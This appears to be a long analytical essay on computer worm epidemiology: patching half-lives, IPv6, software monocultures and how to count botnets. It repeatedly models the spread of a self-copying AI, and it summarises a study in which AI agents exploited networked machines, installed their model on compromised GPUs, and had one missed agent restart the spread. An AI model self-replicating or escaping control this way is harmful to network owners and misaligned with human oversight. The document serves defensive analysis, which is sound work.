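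NotPetya collected logins from infected computers and used ordinary administration tools to run itself on others. Microsoft (2017) found that it tried software exploits only where this failed. A fully patched computer was therefore vulnerable if it accepted an administrator's login that the malware had found elsewhere. In a company where one such login works on thousands of machines, nearly all of them may be vulnerable to an intruder who has it.

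The accounting software also concentrated the outbreak in one country. In its first account of the attack, Microsoft reported that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine had encountered the malware, and that infections followed in 64 other countries. Its early data suggested fewer than 20,000 infections worldwide, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, but that cannot be the full total if Merck alone had over 40,000.

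### The sparse addresses of IPv6

Vulnerable devices are spread far more thinly across IPv6 addresses than across a dense company network. *Worm propagation strategies in an IPv6 Internet* (Bellovin, Cheswick and Keromytis, 2006) estimates that finding a target by blind scanning takes about 2⁹⁶ times as much work as under IPv4. A worm that makes 358 attempts a minute from each infected machine, and is removed from each after a day, would need about 7 × 10³² vulnerable devices to keep spreading, far more than anyone will ever build. Favouring nearby addresses does not help enough by itself, because a single local network usually has 2⁶⁴ possible addresses, and one machine scanning at Slammer's speed would need about 146 million years to try them all.

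However, a worm can find addresses without guessing. Email worms take them from their victims' address books, so the size of the IPv6 address space makes no difference. Newman, Forrest and Balthrop (2002), in *Email networks and the spread of computer viruses*, mapped these connections for 16,881 users of one large computer installation. The links run in one direction, since people often have the address of someone who does not have theirs. This kind of spread depends on how many vulnerable contacts each machine has, not on the share of all possible addresses that are vulnerable.

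Computers also store the addresses of servers they use, and servers log the machines that connect to them. Bellovin and colleagues expected worms to use such records to reach new organisations and then spread quickly inside each one. They based this on reasoning, with no IPv6 outbreak to measure. Kamra, Feng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model in *The Effect of DNS Delays on Worm Propagation in an IPv6 Internet*. They found that a worm that used the internet's naming services could spread about as fast as a random-scanning worm on IPv4.

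IPv6 still removes the simplest kind of attack, in which a worm picks addresses at random. Bellovin and colleagues thought this might prevent another Slammer, because a worm that has to look up its targets needs more code. Looking up targets is less of an obstacle for an AI, which could read the files on a compromised machine and work out which other machines it normally contacts. Administrators also can no longer find forgotten devices by scanning every address, but they can collect lists of active machines from their routers. Those lists need protection because they would be just as useful to an intruder.

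## How much does faster patching slow an outbreak?

Patching lowers *V*, the number of vulnerable devices, so it slows a worm and may push it below the epidemic threshold. How much it helps depends on when owners patch. They may have weeks or months to do so before a worm appears, which would lower the density it starts with. Once the worm is spreading, the time they have depends on how quickly the number of infected devices doubles.

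### Patching before the worm appears

The patch half-life, *H*, is the time owners take to patch half of the vulnerable devices. If they patch half of those remaining in each further period *H*, a share 2^(−*G*/*H*) of the original devices is still vulnerable after a time *G*. Because *K* is proportional to *V*, a worm that arrives then has a doubling time 2^(*G*/*H*) times as long as on the first day.

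Code Red's main outbreak began on 19 July 2001, 31 days after the flaw became known, according to the dates in Zou and colleagues. If owners had been patching with a half-life of 20 days, the 360,000 machines still vulnerable on 19 July would have been 34 per cent of the original number. A half-life of 10 days would have left only 12 per cent, or about 123,000 machines, since halving the half-life squares the remaining share. Code Red would then have doubled every 67 minutes instead of every 23. Starting from one host, it would have infected about 5,000 machines by midnight instead of more than 359,000.

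### Patching during the outbreak

Now suppose that patching begins at the same moment as the worm. Let *D* be the worm's doubling time at the start, so that its initial growth rate is *K* = 0.69/*D*. The number of vulnerable machines halves every *H*, and the growth rate halves with it, to *K* × 2^(−*t*/*H*) at time *t*. Adding up this falling rate over all future time gives *KH*/0.69, which is simply *H*/*D*. The number of infected hosts can therefore never grow by more than a factor of

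e^(*H*/*D*).

The worm can grow at most about 22,000-fold if the patch half-life is ten times the doubling time, and at most 2.7-fold if the two are equal. Half of the exponent in this limit comes from the first half-life, so with a ratio of ten the worm can grow 148-fold in that time and at most 148-fold again afterwards.

To limit a worm to thousandfold growth, patching must halve the number of vulnerable machines within 6.9 of the worm's doubling times. That is 2.6 hours for Code Red and one minute for Slammer. A more realistic half-life is 20 to 30 days, which is 200,000 to 300,000 of Slammer's doubling times. At that ratio the formula sets no useful limit, and Slammer ran out of machines to infect long before patching could matter.

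Patching can limit a slow outbreak far more than a fast one. Zhou and Freeman considered a self-copying AI that spreads at roughly the pace of doubling every three days. If an outbreak doubled that fast at first, it would grow about a thousandfold in total if half of the remaining vulnerable devices were patched every three weeks, and about tenfold if half were patched every week.

The formula assumes that patches reach only uninfected machines and that infected ones keep attacking forever. Cleaning infected machines as well would reduce the total, so this assumption makes the limit too high.

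It also assumes that the worm spends nearly all its time looking for the next vulnerable machine. An AI might instead spend most of its time copying itself. If it needs one minute to find a machine and 30 minutes to transfer its weights, halving the number of vulnerable machines lengthens the cycle only from 31 minutes to 32. Patching would then barely slow the spread until vulnerable machines became very scarce, and the outbreak could grow well past e^(*H*/*D*).

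### The two-factor model

Owners do not patch at a steady pace, because many of them act only when they hear about an outbreak. Zou and colleagues built this into their model of Code Red, which they call the two-factor worm model because it combines countermeasures with congestion. Let *S* be the number of machines that are vulnerable and not yet infected, *I* the number now infected, and *J* the number that the worm has ever infected. With δ as the removal rate, the model is

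d*S*/d*t* = −β*SI* − μ*SJ*

d*I*/d*t* = β*SI* − δ*I*

β = β₀(1 − *I*/*V*)^η.

The term β*SI* stands for new infections, and μ*SJ* stands for patching, which speeds up as more machines are infected and the news spreads. In the last line, the infection rate β drops as infected machines clog the network, and the exponent η sets how sharply it drops.

For Code Red, Zou and colleagues used a million vulnerable machines, with β₀*V* = 0.8, μ*V* = 0.06 and δ = 0.05 per time step, and η = 3. With these values, the initial reproduction number is 16, and owners at first patch only about eight uninfected machines for every hundred that the worm infects. When the worm has reached one per cent of the machines, patching has protected less than a tenth of one per cent. Patching that depends on news of the outbreak hardly affects the exponential phase and has most of its effect later.

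The number of actively infected machines in the model peaks at time step 29 and then falls, in line with the late drop in Code Red's traffic. Network telescope data also show that more than 150,000 of roughly 350,000 infected machines had stopped sending worm traffic before midnight. But the model treats every removed machine as immune, while some owners had only restarted their machines, which removed the worm but left the flaw open.

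Zou and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match the observed curve. A good fit therefore shows that patching and congestion together can explain the decline, but not how much each contributed. A model with more patching and less congestion might have fit about as well.

### How fast owners patch

After Code Red's first outbreak, Moore and his colleagues checked random daily samples of the machines it had infected. *The Attack of the Clones*, by Nappa, Johnson and colleagues, reviews this earlier work and reports that owners were slow to patch until the worm came back about two weeks later, when many patched at once. The two outbreaks also allow a rough estimate of the half-life of the number of vulnerable machines. If that number fell to between 40 and 77 per cent of its July level in 13 days, its half-life was between 10 and 34 days.

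The same review describes two waves of patching for a 2002 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, one after the announcement and one after a worm called Slapper. Eric Rescorla, who measured them, fitted a half-life of 6.3 days and found almost no patching after a month. A later analysis of 30 million scans by the security company Qualys found half-lives of 20 to 30 days for flaws that attackers could exploit over the network.

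Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, became public on 7 April 2014. It let attackers read a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites and estimated that 24 to 55 per cent of those with encrypted connections had been vulnerable at first. Two days after disclosure the share was 11.5 per cent, which implies a half-life of one to two days. By 4 June it had fallen only to 3.1 per cent, with most of that drop in the first two weeks.

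Large operators patched fastest, and every vulnerable site among the 500 most popular was patched within 48 hours. Across the whole IPv4 internet, just ten networks held more than half of the vulnerable servers Durumeric and colleagues found. When several of those networks patched on 22 and 23 April, the vulnerable share fell from 4.6 to 2.6 per cent in a day. The density of vulnerable devices can therefore drop suddenly when a few companies patch, then barely change for weeks.

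Patching speed varies even more among programs on personal computers. Nappa and colleagues followed 1,593 flaws disclosed between 2008 and 2012 in ten programs, using records from 8.4 million Windows computers running Symantec's security software. Half of the vulnerable copies of Chrome typically had a patch after 15 days, compared with 79 days for Microsoft Word and 268 for QuickTime. No patch for Wireshark, a network analysis tool that had no automatic updates, reached half of the copies during the study. Most of these flaws require a user to open a file or visit a page, so they would not suit a worm that spreads unaided, but the same patching habits and update systems affect other software.

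The newest large data sets cover flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA, the US cyber defence agency, lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports on more than a billion repair records from Qualys customers, each covering one flaw on one machine. In 2025, 35 per cent of the flaws were still open 28 days after CISA listed them, up from 27 per cent in 2024. The 2025 figure corresponds to a half-life of about 18 days, assuming a steady rate of patching.

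Other measures suggest slower patching. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which draws on the Qualys records, gives a median of 43 days for organisations to resolve a listed flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of such flaws in 2025, down from 38 per cent. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days. Yet Abbasi puts the median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it at nine days. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counts, since an organisation can repair most of its machines in nine days and still need weeks for the last one. A worm's speed depends on the share of machines still unpatched, so the Qualys curve is the best guide.

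| Devices and flaws | Patch half-life |
|---|---|
| Web servers between Code Red's two outbreaks, 2001 | 10 to 34 days (inferred) |
| Servers with an OpenSSL flaw, 2002 | 6.3 days |
| Chrome, 2008–2012 | 15 days |
| Word, 2008–2012 | 79 days |
| Popular websites after Heartbleed, first two days | 1 to 2 days (inferred) |
| The same websites over the next eight weeks | 30 days on average (inferred) |
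| Flaws in CISA's catalogue, 2025 | about 18 days (inferred) |

Verizon suggests that organisations' patching processes may be close to a maximum speed, which it calls a "speed of light". According to the security company runZero, Verizon found that organisations at their best fix 30 to 40 per cent of the listed flaws in the first week. Abbasi of Qualys, which sells automated patching, concludes that only automation can close the gap. The limit does seem to apply only to repairs that wait for human approval. A study of 300 million Windows computers, cited by Nappa and colleagues, found that automatic updates brought a new patch to 80 per cent of them within 24 hours, which corresponds to a half-life of about ten hours for unpatched computers.

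Even ten hours is 27 times Code Red's doubling time, long enough for unchecked growth to multiply infections by about 130 million, so automatic updates that started with the worm would have been too late to contain it. Starting them a day earlier would have patched four fifths of the vulnerable machines and made the worm's doubling time five times as long.

### From patch to worm

Most famous worms exploited flaws that already had a patch. The table includes Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers from late 2008, and WannaCry, which encrypted files on Windows computers in May 2017. The last column shows how many computers would still have been vulnerable to each worm if the number of unpatched computers had fallen with a steady 20-day half-life.

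| Worm | Time from patch to worm | Machines still vulnerable at a 20-day half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red, 2001 | 1 month | 34% |
| Slammer, 2003 | 6 months | 0.2% |
| Witty, 2004 | 1 day | 97% |
| Conficker, 2008 | 4 weeks | 38% |
| WannaCry, 2017 | 8 weeks | 14% |

Owners had almost no time to patch before Witty, but they had half a year before Slammer. With a 20-day half-life, only about one in 600 of the originally vulnerable machines would still have been vulnerable by then. Slammer's 75,000 victims would then imply some 44 million vulnerable database servers at the start. For comparison, a survey that Zou and colleagues cite counted about six million web servers running Microsoft's software in mid-2001. A steady half-life therefore cannot describe patching over six months, and many of Slammer's victims must have belonged to a group whose owners were hardly patching at all.

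### Machines that nobody patches

Nearly every data set includes a group of devices that stay vulnerable for a long time. In 2008, Debian, a version of Linux, was found to have been producing weak encryption keys. Six months later, 30 per cent of the affected servers in one study still had the problem. In the Qualys records for 2025, about 9 per cent of the listed flaws, or 47 million cases, had no prospect of being fixed soon.

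Some owners do not know they have anything to patch. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 types of device and software package vulnerable to Heartbleed, including printers, security cameras, storage boxes and a pizza shop's sales system. If the maker has stopped supporting a product, no patch will come. Other patches arrive late because they have to pass through several companies. Nappa and colleagues cite a typical delay of 30 to 40 weeks for flaws in the core of Android phones, where the phone's manufacturer has to deliver the fix.

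A patched computer can also become vulnerable again. Printer drivers sometimes install an old copy of Adobe Reader for reading the manual. Unused copies of software also help to explain why Chrome took 246 days to reach 90 per cent patched in Nappa's data, while an earlier study of browsers in active use found 97 per cent up to date within 21 days. An unused copy matters less to a worm's spread unless an attacker can get it to run.

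This long tail undermines the limit of e^(*H*/*D*), which relies on the growth rate falling towards zero. If owners never patch 9 per cent of the vulnerable machines, the growth rate stops falling at 9 per cent of its original level. In Code Red's case, 32,400 machines would have remained, still about four times the threshold if owners cleaned up infected machines after one day on average. The number of infected machines would have doubled about every six hours. To get below the threshold, owners would have had to patch nearly 98 per cent of the vulnerable machines.

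### Time to attack in 2026

Attackers took weeks or months to release most of these worms, partly because a reliable exploit is hard to build. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) identifies this as the main obstacle to a worm like WannaCry, which needs an exploit that works on widely used software without any action by the user and gives the attacker extensive control. WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits from the US National Security Agency that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017, and both worms appeared within two months of the leak.

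The time to attack was shrinking before AI could do much of this work. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated a mean time to exploit of 63 days in 2018 and minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks in 2025 began, on average, before the patch came out, according to Security Boulevard's *The Remediation Paradox* (2026). The average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and few of those would suit a worm. AI probably explains little of the fall, since the figure was already negative in 2024. Halstead and Righetti describe the leading models of late 2025 as good at finding flaws but weak at building exploits. In Verizon's data, which end in November 2025, less than 2.5 per cent of AI-assisted malware used techniques with at most one known earlier example.

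Halstead and Righetti write that AI became dramatically better at building exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Before Mythos, they had asked experts and forecasters when AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop worm-grade exploits within three months. The median expert answered 2031 and the median forecaster 2029, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably affecting how quickly people discover and exploit flaws.

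A campaign that began on 31 August shows how short the delay can now be. Four days after two flaws in print-management software were disclosed, one operator set a few hundred AI agents to work on them. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), citing an investigation by the security company GreyNoise, reports that the agents wrote the exploits, obtained a list of targets and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning, they broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The agents ran on a cheap model with openly published weights, and their victims eventually numbered 395 organisations in 48 countries. The operator's agents did the attacking and the victims' machines did not spread it further, so this was not a worm.

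In October, details of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*, it was still unclear on 27 October how many attacks had succeeded.

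Attackers may not need a detailed leak to find a flaw before it is patched. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public patch. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, and that practice becomes riskier if a rumour is enough for attackers to find the flaw.

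A worm gains more from a faster exploit when owners would otherwise have patched more machines before the attack. In Nappa's older data, owners had typically patched at most 14 per cent of vulnerable machines by the time an exploit appeared, so attacking on the first day would speed up a worm's early growth by only about a sixth. The gain is much larger for a flaw that would otherwise have gone unused for a month. If owners patch half the remaining vulnerable machines every 20 days, cutting the delay before an exploit from 31 days to four raises the share still vulnerable from 34 to 87 per cent, and the worm doubles about 2.5 times as fast.

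With a zero-day, the outbreak can grow before a patch exists. If the maker needs a time *T* to release one, the limit on total growth rises to 2^(*T*/*D*) × e^(*H*/*D*). For an AI that doubles every three days (*D*) and a patch half-life of 18 days (*H*), the limit is about 400-fold if a patch is available from the start and about 10,000-fold if it takes two weeks to arrive.

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first. Halstead and Righetti asked a small group of experts and forecasters about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start with a powerful model before its general release, and several doubted that this would be long enough. If every patch were ready on the first day and the number of vulnerable machines halved every 20 days, under 2 per cent would still be vulnerable after four months. If 9 per cent of machines were never patched and the rest followed that rate,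 the figure would be about 10 per cent. In practice, defenders would first have to find the flaws and write the patches.

*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA shortened the deadline for US civilian agencies to fix, disable or disconnect systems with the most serious flaws to three days, partly because hackers were using AI. But faster discovery also gives owners more to patch, and in 2025 they fell behind even though they patched more than ever. The number of cases in the Qualys records rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, though some of that growth may reflect more machines under observation.

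An AI that can find new flaws can also switch to a second one when owners patch the first. The second flaw has its own population of vulnerable machines, which owners have only begun to patch.

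## Does a mix of hardware and software protect a network?

An exploit normally works on one program or a few closely related ones, so a worm with a single exploit cannot infect machines that run something else. For this reason, some security experts have long argued that organisations should run a mix of systems. Others reply that a mix is expensive and protects less than it seems to. The case for a mix weakens further if an AI can attack each kind of machine in a different way.

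### The monoculture debate

In farming, a monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which one disease can destroy. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer thinks the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word to computers, in 1997. The term reached a wider public in September 2003, when seven security specialists, including Geer, criticised the dominance of Microsoft. Windows then accounted for about 94 per cent of consumer operating systems sold in the United States.

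Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, distinguish random faults from attacks. A company can guard against random faults by keeping spare machines, because two machines rarely break at once. But if the spares have the same flaw as the rest, a worm can infect them too. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or in a critical industry. The trade association that published the report had warned against software monopolies during the Microsoft antitrust case, though it says the seven authors reached their conclusions independently.

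Cost was the most common objection to mixing systems. In *Monoculture*, a debate between Geer and Aucsmith (2003), Aucsmith pointed out that airlines limit how many types of aircraft they buy, even though a design defect could ground a whole type, because each extra type needs its own parts and training. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation used ten unrelated operating systems, any one flaw would expose only about a tenth of its machines, but doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable for personal computers.

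Schneier, one of the seven specialists, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he writes that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, settings and patches. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million machines out of more than a billion possible victims. He also argues that one system locked down by experts is safer than two run by people who know neither well, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) similarly argues that staff who add a second system have twice as many sets of flaws to watch.

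The effect of the extra flaws depends on how many machines the attacker needs. Suppose each operating system has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw in a given month. If a company uses only one system, there is a 10 per cent chance that all its machines are vulnerable. If it divides them equally among ten systems with independent flaws, the chance that at least some are vulnerable rises to 65 per cent, but the chance that more than half are vulnerable falls to about one in 7,000. The average vulnerable share is 10 per cent either way. Variety therefore makes small break-ins more likely and very large outbreaks much rarer. A spreading AI needs a way in and then more machines to spread to, so variety would make it easier for the AI to get in but harder for it to spread.

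The calculation assumes that different systems have different flaws, which is often untrue. Most versions of Linux come with the same remote-login program and web server. Heartbleed affected so many kinds of device because they all used the same encryption library. Shared habits have the same effect as shared code. The Mirai botnet took over cameras and routers of many brands by trying default passwords. A network with twenty brands of device may therefore have far fewer than twenty independent sets of weaknesses.

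*Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports on a workshop that considered this trade-off for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop endorsed the plan. Its experts believed, though they had no data to confirm it, that most break-ins exploited badly chosen settings, and specialists can get one standard set-up right more easily than hundreds of different ones.

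The workshop also warned that attackers would then look for flaws in the standard software. It recommended automated diversity, in which each computer arranges the same program differently in memory. An exploit written for one arrangement will usually crash the program on another machine instead of taking control. This gives some of the benefit of variety without the need to run several systems, but it doesn't always work, and a crash can be serious too. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has guessed or stolen a password.

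### Different software on neighbouring machines

If only two or three suitable systems exist, the protection they provide depends on which machines run which system. O'Donnell and Sethu (2004), in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, treated this as a version of map colouring, where neighbouring countries must have different colours, with machines as the countries and software packages as the colours. A worm with one exploit can cross a link only if the machines at both ends run the vulnerable package. If the assignment leaves few such links, the vulnerable machines form separate groups, and the worm cannot spread from one group to another.

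In a grid where each machine links only to its four nearest neighbours, two software packages can alternate like the squares of a chessboard. No machine then has a neighbour with the same package, so a worm that can attack only one package cannot leave the machine where it starts. If the owner assigns the two packages at random instead, each machine has on average two neighbours with its own package, and the worm can infect whole clusters.

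O'Donnell and Sethu tested several methods of assigning software packages to machines in simulations of a network drawn from email traffic at their university. The network tolerated attacks better under methods that combined several strategies than under any one strategy alone. In *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, O'Donnell measured success by counting disconnected pieces and links between machines with the same software.

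O'Donnell and Sethu found in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* that even a random mix of software raises the epidemic threshold, and that a planned assignment raises it further. A network with one hub and 10,000 neighbours shows why. If the owner spreads three packages at random, the hub still shares a package with about 3,300 neighbours. The largest eigenvalue of such a network is the square root of the number of neighbours, so the threshold rises only by a factor of about 1.7. If the owner instead gives the hub one package and all its neighbours another, a worm with one exploit cannot cross any of the links.

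Placement matters much less when every machine can contact every other, as in many office networks. If such a network has 30 machines, with ten running each of three software packages, a worm with an exploit for one package can infect all ten machines that run it, wherever they are in the network. The other 20 are safe from it only because they run something else. Placement also matters much less against a worm that scans the internet at random.

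All these results also depend on the worm having few exploits. On the chessboard network, a worm with one exploit can't leave its first machine, but it could cross every link if it had an exploit for each package. In 2001, the Nimda worm could already spread through any of five weaknesses.

### An attacker that can use many weaknesses

Suppose a network has 30 different weaknesses, each present on 2 per cent of hosts independently of the others. The probability that a host has none of them is 0.98³⁰, or about 55 per cent. The density of vulnerable hosts is therefore 2 per cent for an attacker that can use only one weakness, but about 45 per cent for an attacker that can use all 30.

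If owners eliminate the single weakness that a traditional worm uses, it has no vulnerable hosts left. When the attacker can exploit 30 weaknesses, eliminating one lowers the density of vulnerable hosts only from 45 to 44 per cent. Owners would have to eliminate about 17 to halve it.

The result also depends heavily on whether the weaknesses affect the same hosts. Each row of the table has 30 weaknesses, each affecting 2 per cent of the network.

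| Where the weaknesses are | Vulnerable hosts | After eliminating one weakness | After eliminating 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the same neglected hosts | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Only within a neglected tenth of hosts, each on a random fifth of them | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Independent of one another | 45% | 44% | 26% |
| No host has more than one | 60% | 58% | 30% |

The density at the bottom of the table is 30 times the density at the top, although a survey that counted each weakness separately would give the same figures for both networks. An estimate of how fast a flexible attacker could spread requires the number of hosts with at least one usable weakness, and adding up the separate counts gives only an upper limit on that number.

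When weaknesses overlap on the same hosts, fewer hosts are vulnerable, but each is harder to secure. Suppose an owner cleans an infected machine and fixes only the weakness that the attacker used. About 27 per cent of such machines can be infected again through another weakness if the weaknesses are independent, but all of them can if the weaknesses fall on the same hosts. Replacing or disconnecting the small group of neglected hosts would then protect the network far more than any single patch.

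Real networks probably lie somewhere between these cases. Weaknesses tend to cluster on neglected devices, because an owner who skips one update is likely to skip others. But a mix of hardware and software spreads weaknesses across different devices, since a printer cannot have a flaw in database software that it does not run. A mix that would stop a worm with one exploit may therefore leave more of the network vulnerable to an attacker that can exploit every weakness.

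### The Toronto worm

In June 2026, researchers led from the University of Toronto published a test of such an attacker in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Their worm had no fixed set of exploits. An AI model examined each machine, suggested how to get in, tried it, and changed its approach if the attempt failed. The model was an unmodified open-weight one from 2025, so anyone could download it, and it fitted on a single high-end graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The researchers withheld the model's name and many details of the harness.

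The test network imitated a company's and consisted of 33 virtual machines cut off from the internet. Of these, 25 were Linux servers and workstations, four were Windows machines and four were IoT devices, such as a printer and a camera. The IoT devices also ran a version of Linux, so the network was less varied than it looks.

Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness on every machine. Some were published software flaws, including the one that WannaCry used. Others were common mistakes, such as default or reused passwords, services that required no login, and web applications that ran commands hidden in a visitor's input. Three machines had flaws disclosed in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The network had no antivirus software, active firewall or intrusion detection system, and any machine could contact any other.

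The test ran 15 times, for seven days each. Each run started from one compromised machine, and the worm had no prior information about the network. On average, it gained administrator access to 23.1 hosts and put working copies of its agent on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. It took about five days to reach half of the hosts. The longest chains of copies were seven generations long.

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 hosts, or 70 per cent. The paper puts this at 73.8 per cent of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of weaknesses that the worm correctly identified.

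The copies in these 15 runs also did not include the model, which ran on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. The compromised machines sent their requests to that pool. Guan and colleagues tested separately whether the agent could set up the model on a compromised machine with a GPU. Starting with administrator access, it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts. Together, the two experiments support the claim that an AI worm could supply its own computing power, but no run combined the whole spread with copying the model.

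Individual attacks often failed. Across the 15 runs, the agents made 954 attempts and correctly identified the weakness in 785 of them. They gained administrator access in 346, or 36 per cent of all attempts and 44 per cent of those in which they had identified the weakness. When an agent knew the weakness but could not exploit it, the cause was usually a mistake in its attack code or tool settings. In a quarter of these failures, the agent could not find the exact part of the system that contained the weakness. Some agents that failed to identify the real weakness had invented one.

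Retries made up for many of these errors, because each new copy of the AI worm could attack hosts that earlier copies had failed to enter. The worm broke into one machine on the first attempt in all 15 runs, but into two others only once each in about 50 attempts. It failed in 22 of 30 attempts on the machine with the flaw that WannaCry exploited. The AI worm was far more flexible than WannaCry, but it was not especially reliable even with one of the best-known exploits.

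The agents could also use flaws that the model had not learned about in training. When the harness supplied public information about the three recent flaws, the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. The model would therefore not need to contain a library of known exploits, although somebody would still have to publish the information.

The mix of machines made some difference. The worm took over IoT devices in 50 of 60 opportunities and Windows machines in 31 of 60, counting each host in each run as one opportunity. Guan and colleagues think the model did worse on Windows because it had to use text commands, while most Windows advice in its training data is written for a screen with menus. There were only four machines of each type, so the particular weaknesses planted on them may explain part of the gap. Variety can still slow an AI that is better at attacking some systems than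 others, but that protection will shrink as models improve.

One accident showed how a shared password can cancel out the protection that mixed hardware and software gives a network. In a run excluded from the main results, the researchers mistakenly packaged administrator passwords for the whole network with the worm's code. The agents found the passwords and spread much faster. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped what they thought were all the agents, but they missed one, which shared the passwords again and started a second wave.

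### Patching and the number of targets

Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw cannot stop a worm like this, because it can look for another way in. That was true on their network, where most machines had a weakness of their own and fixing a single software flaw would usually have protected only one of the 33. The weaknesses were mostly spread across different hosts, as in the bottom row of the table, rather than concentrated on a few. But the calculation with independent weaknesses also supports their claim, so the claim does not depend entirely on how they set up the test.

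The worm in the study used no zero-days, so it could not have spread if owners had fixed all the known flaws, passwords and settings. This makes a stronger version of the claim harder to defend. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Tom Vazdar, a professor of AI and cybersecurity who commented on the study, says that when owners patch one hole, the worm finds another. In the same article, Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy, recommends the usual measures of prompt patching, strong passwords and a second form of identification at login.

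Michael Agee, who teaches information technology, calls the test a "target-rich" environment and doubts that the worm would work reliably on even a minimally defended company network. He also expects that basic monitoring would detect the worm's scanning and repeated attacks. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the density of vulnerable devices was artificial and that the test did not measure how well the worm could find rare targets. They did not try to hide the worm's activity, and they expect that even simple divisions within the network would have greatly limited its spread.

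The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how much density matters. The agents made about 64 attempts per run, and 36 per cent succeeded when every host was vulnerable. If only 2 per cent of hosts had been vulnerable, the same number of attempts on randomly chosen targets would have taken over an average of 0.5 hosts in a week. At 45 per cent, the figure would have been about ten. The estimate for 2 per cent is probably too high, because most of the 64 attempts came from copies of the agents that would not have existed with so few takeovers. But an agent that could quickly recognise and skip well-protected machines would have had time for many more attempts.

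## How many weak devices are there, and what have botnets done with them?

In the Toronto test, the researchers planted a weakness in every machine. Nobody has a full list of the weak devices on the real internet, and published totals often count different things. A connected device has some link to a network. An exposed device is one that anybody on the internet can contact. A vulnerable device has a weakness that a particular attacker can use, and a compromised device is already under an attacker's control. A device can be exposed without being vulnerable, or the reverse. An exposed camera may have a strong password, while a TV box that a home router hides from the internet may have none.

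### Three ways to count

Internet-wide scans contact every IPv4 address and record which services respond. They are the best source on exposed devices, but they often give little idea of what those devices are. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, searched scan records for devices infected with Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, but could identify the type or maker from only 31.5 per cent of the responses. Scans often took more than a day, and some devices changed address in the meantime. Mirai also shut down some of the services that scans look for, so when a vulnerable device disappeared from the next scan, its owner might have fixed it or Mirai might have infected it.

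Network telescopes, the blocks of unused addresses that recorded Code Red, count infected devices instead. They work well for malware that scans at random. Malware that spreads in another way, or that comes preinstalled on a device, may never contact an unused address.

A sinkhole is a server that defenders put in place of a botnet's control server. Infected devices often find their controller by looking up a domain name, so anyone who controls that name can receive and count their messages. Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues did this with Torpig, a botnet of Windows computers that stole bank details, in *Your Botnet is My Botnet*. Torpig calculated new domain names from the date, and the researchers registered some of them before its operators did. Over ten days, they received messages from more than 1.2 million IP addresses but only about 180,000 infections, which they told apart by an identifier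 the malware sent.

### Why the totals differ

Counting addresses would have made Torpig look nearly seven times too large, because internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (2023), worked out how much this inflates a count. If a device keeps each address for a time *d* and researchers watch for a time *T*, it appears on average under

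1 + *T*/*d*

addresses. A device that gets a new address every day looks like 29 devices over four weeks.

Shared addresses cause the opposite error, an undercount. Devices behind a home router usually share one address, and some providers put many customers behind a single address. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues counted infected devices separately from their addresses in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). Over ten days in March 2018, they found 20 infected devices per address in South Korea and 3.7 in China, but 0.75 in Brazil, where addresses changed often. A world total based on addresses would therefore undercount infected devices in some countries and overcount them in others.

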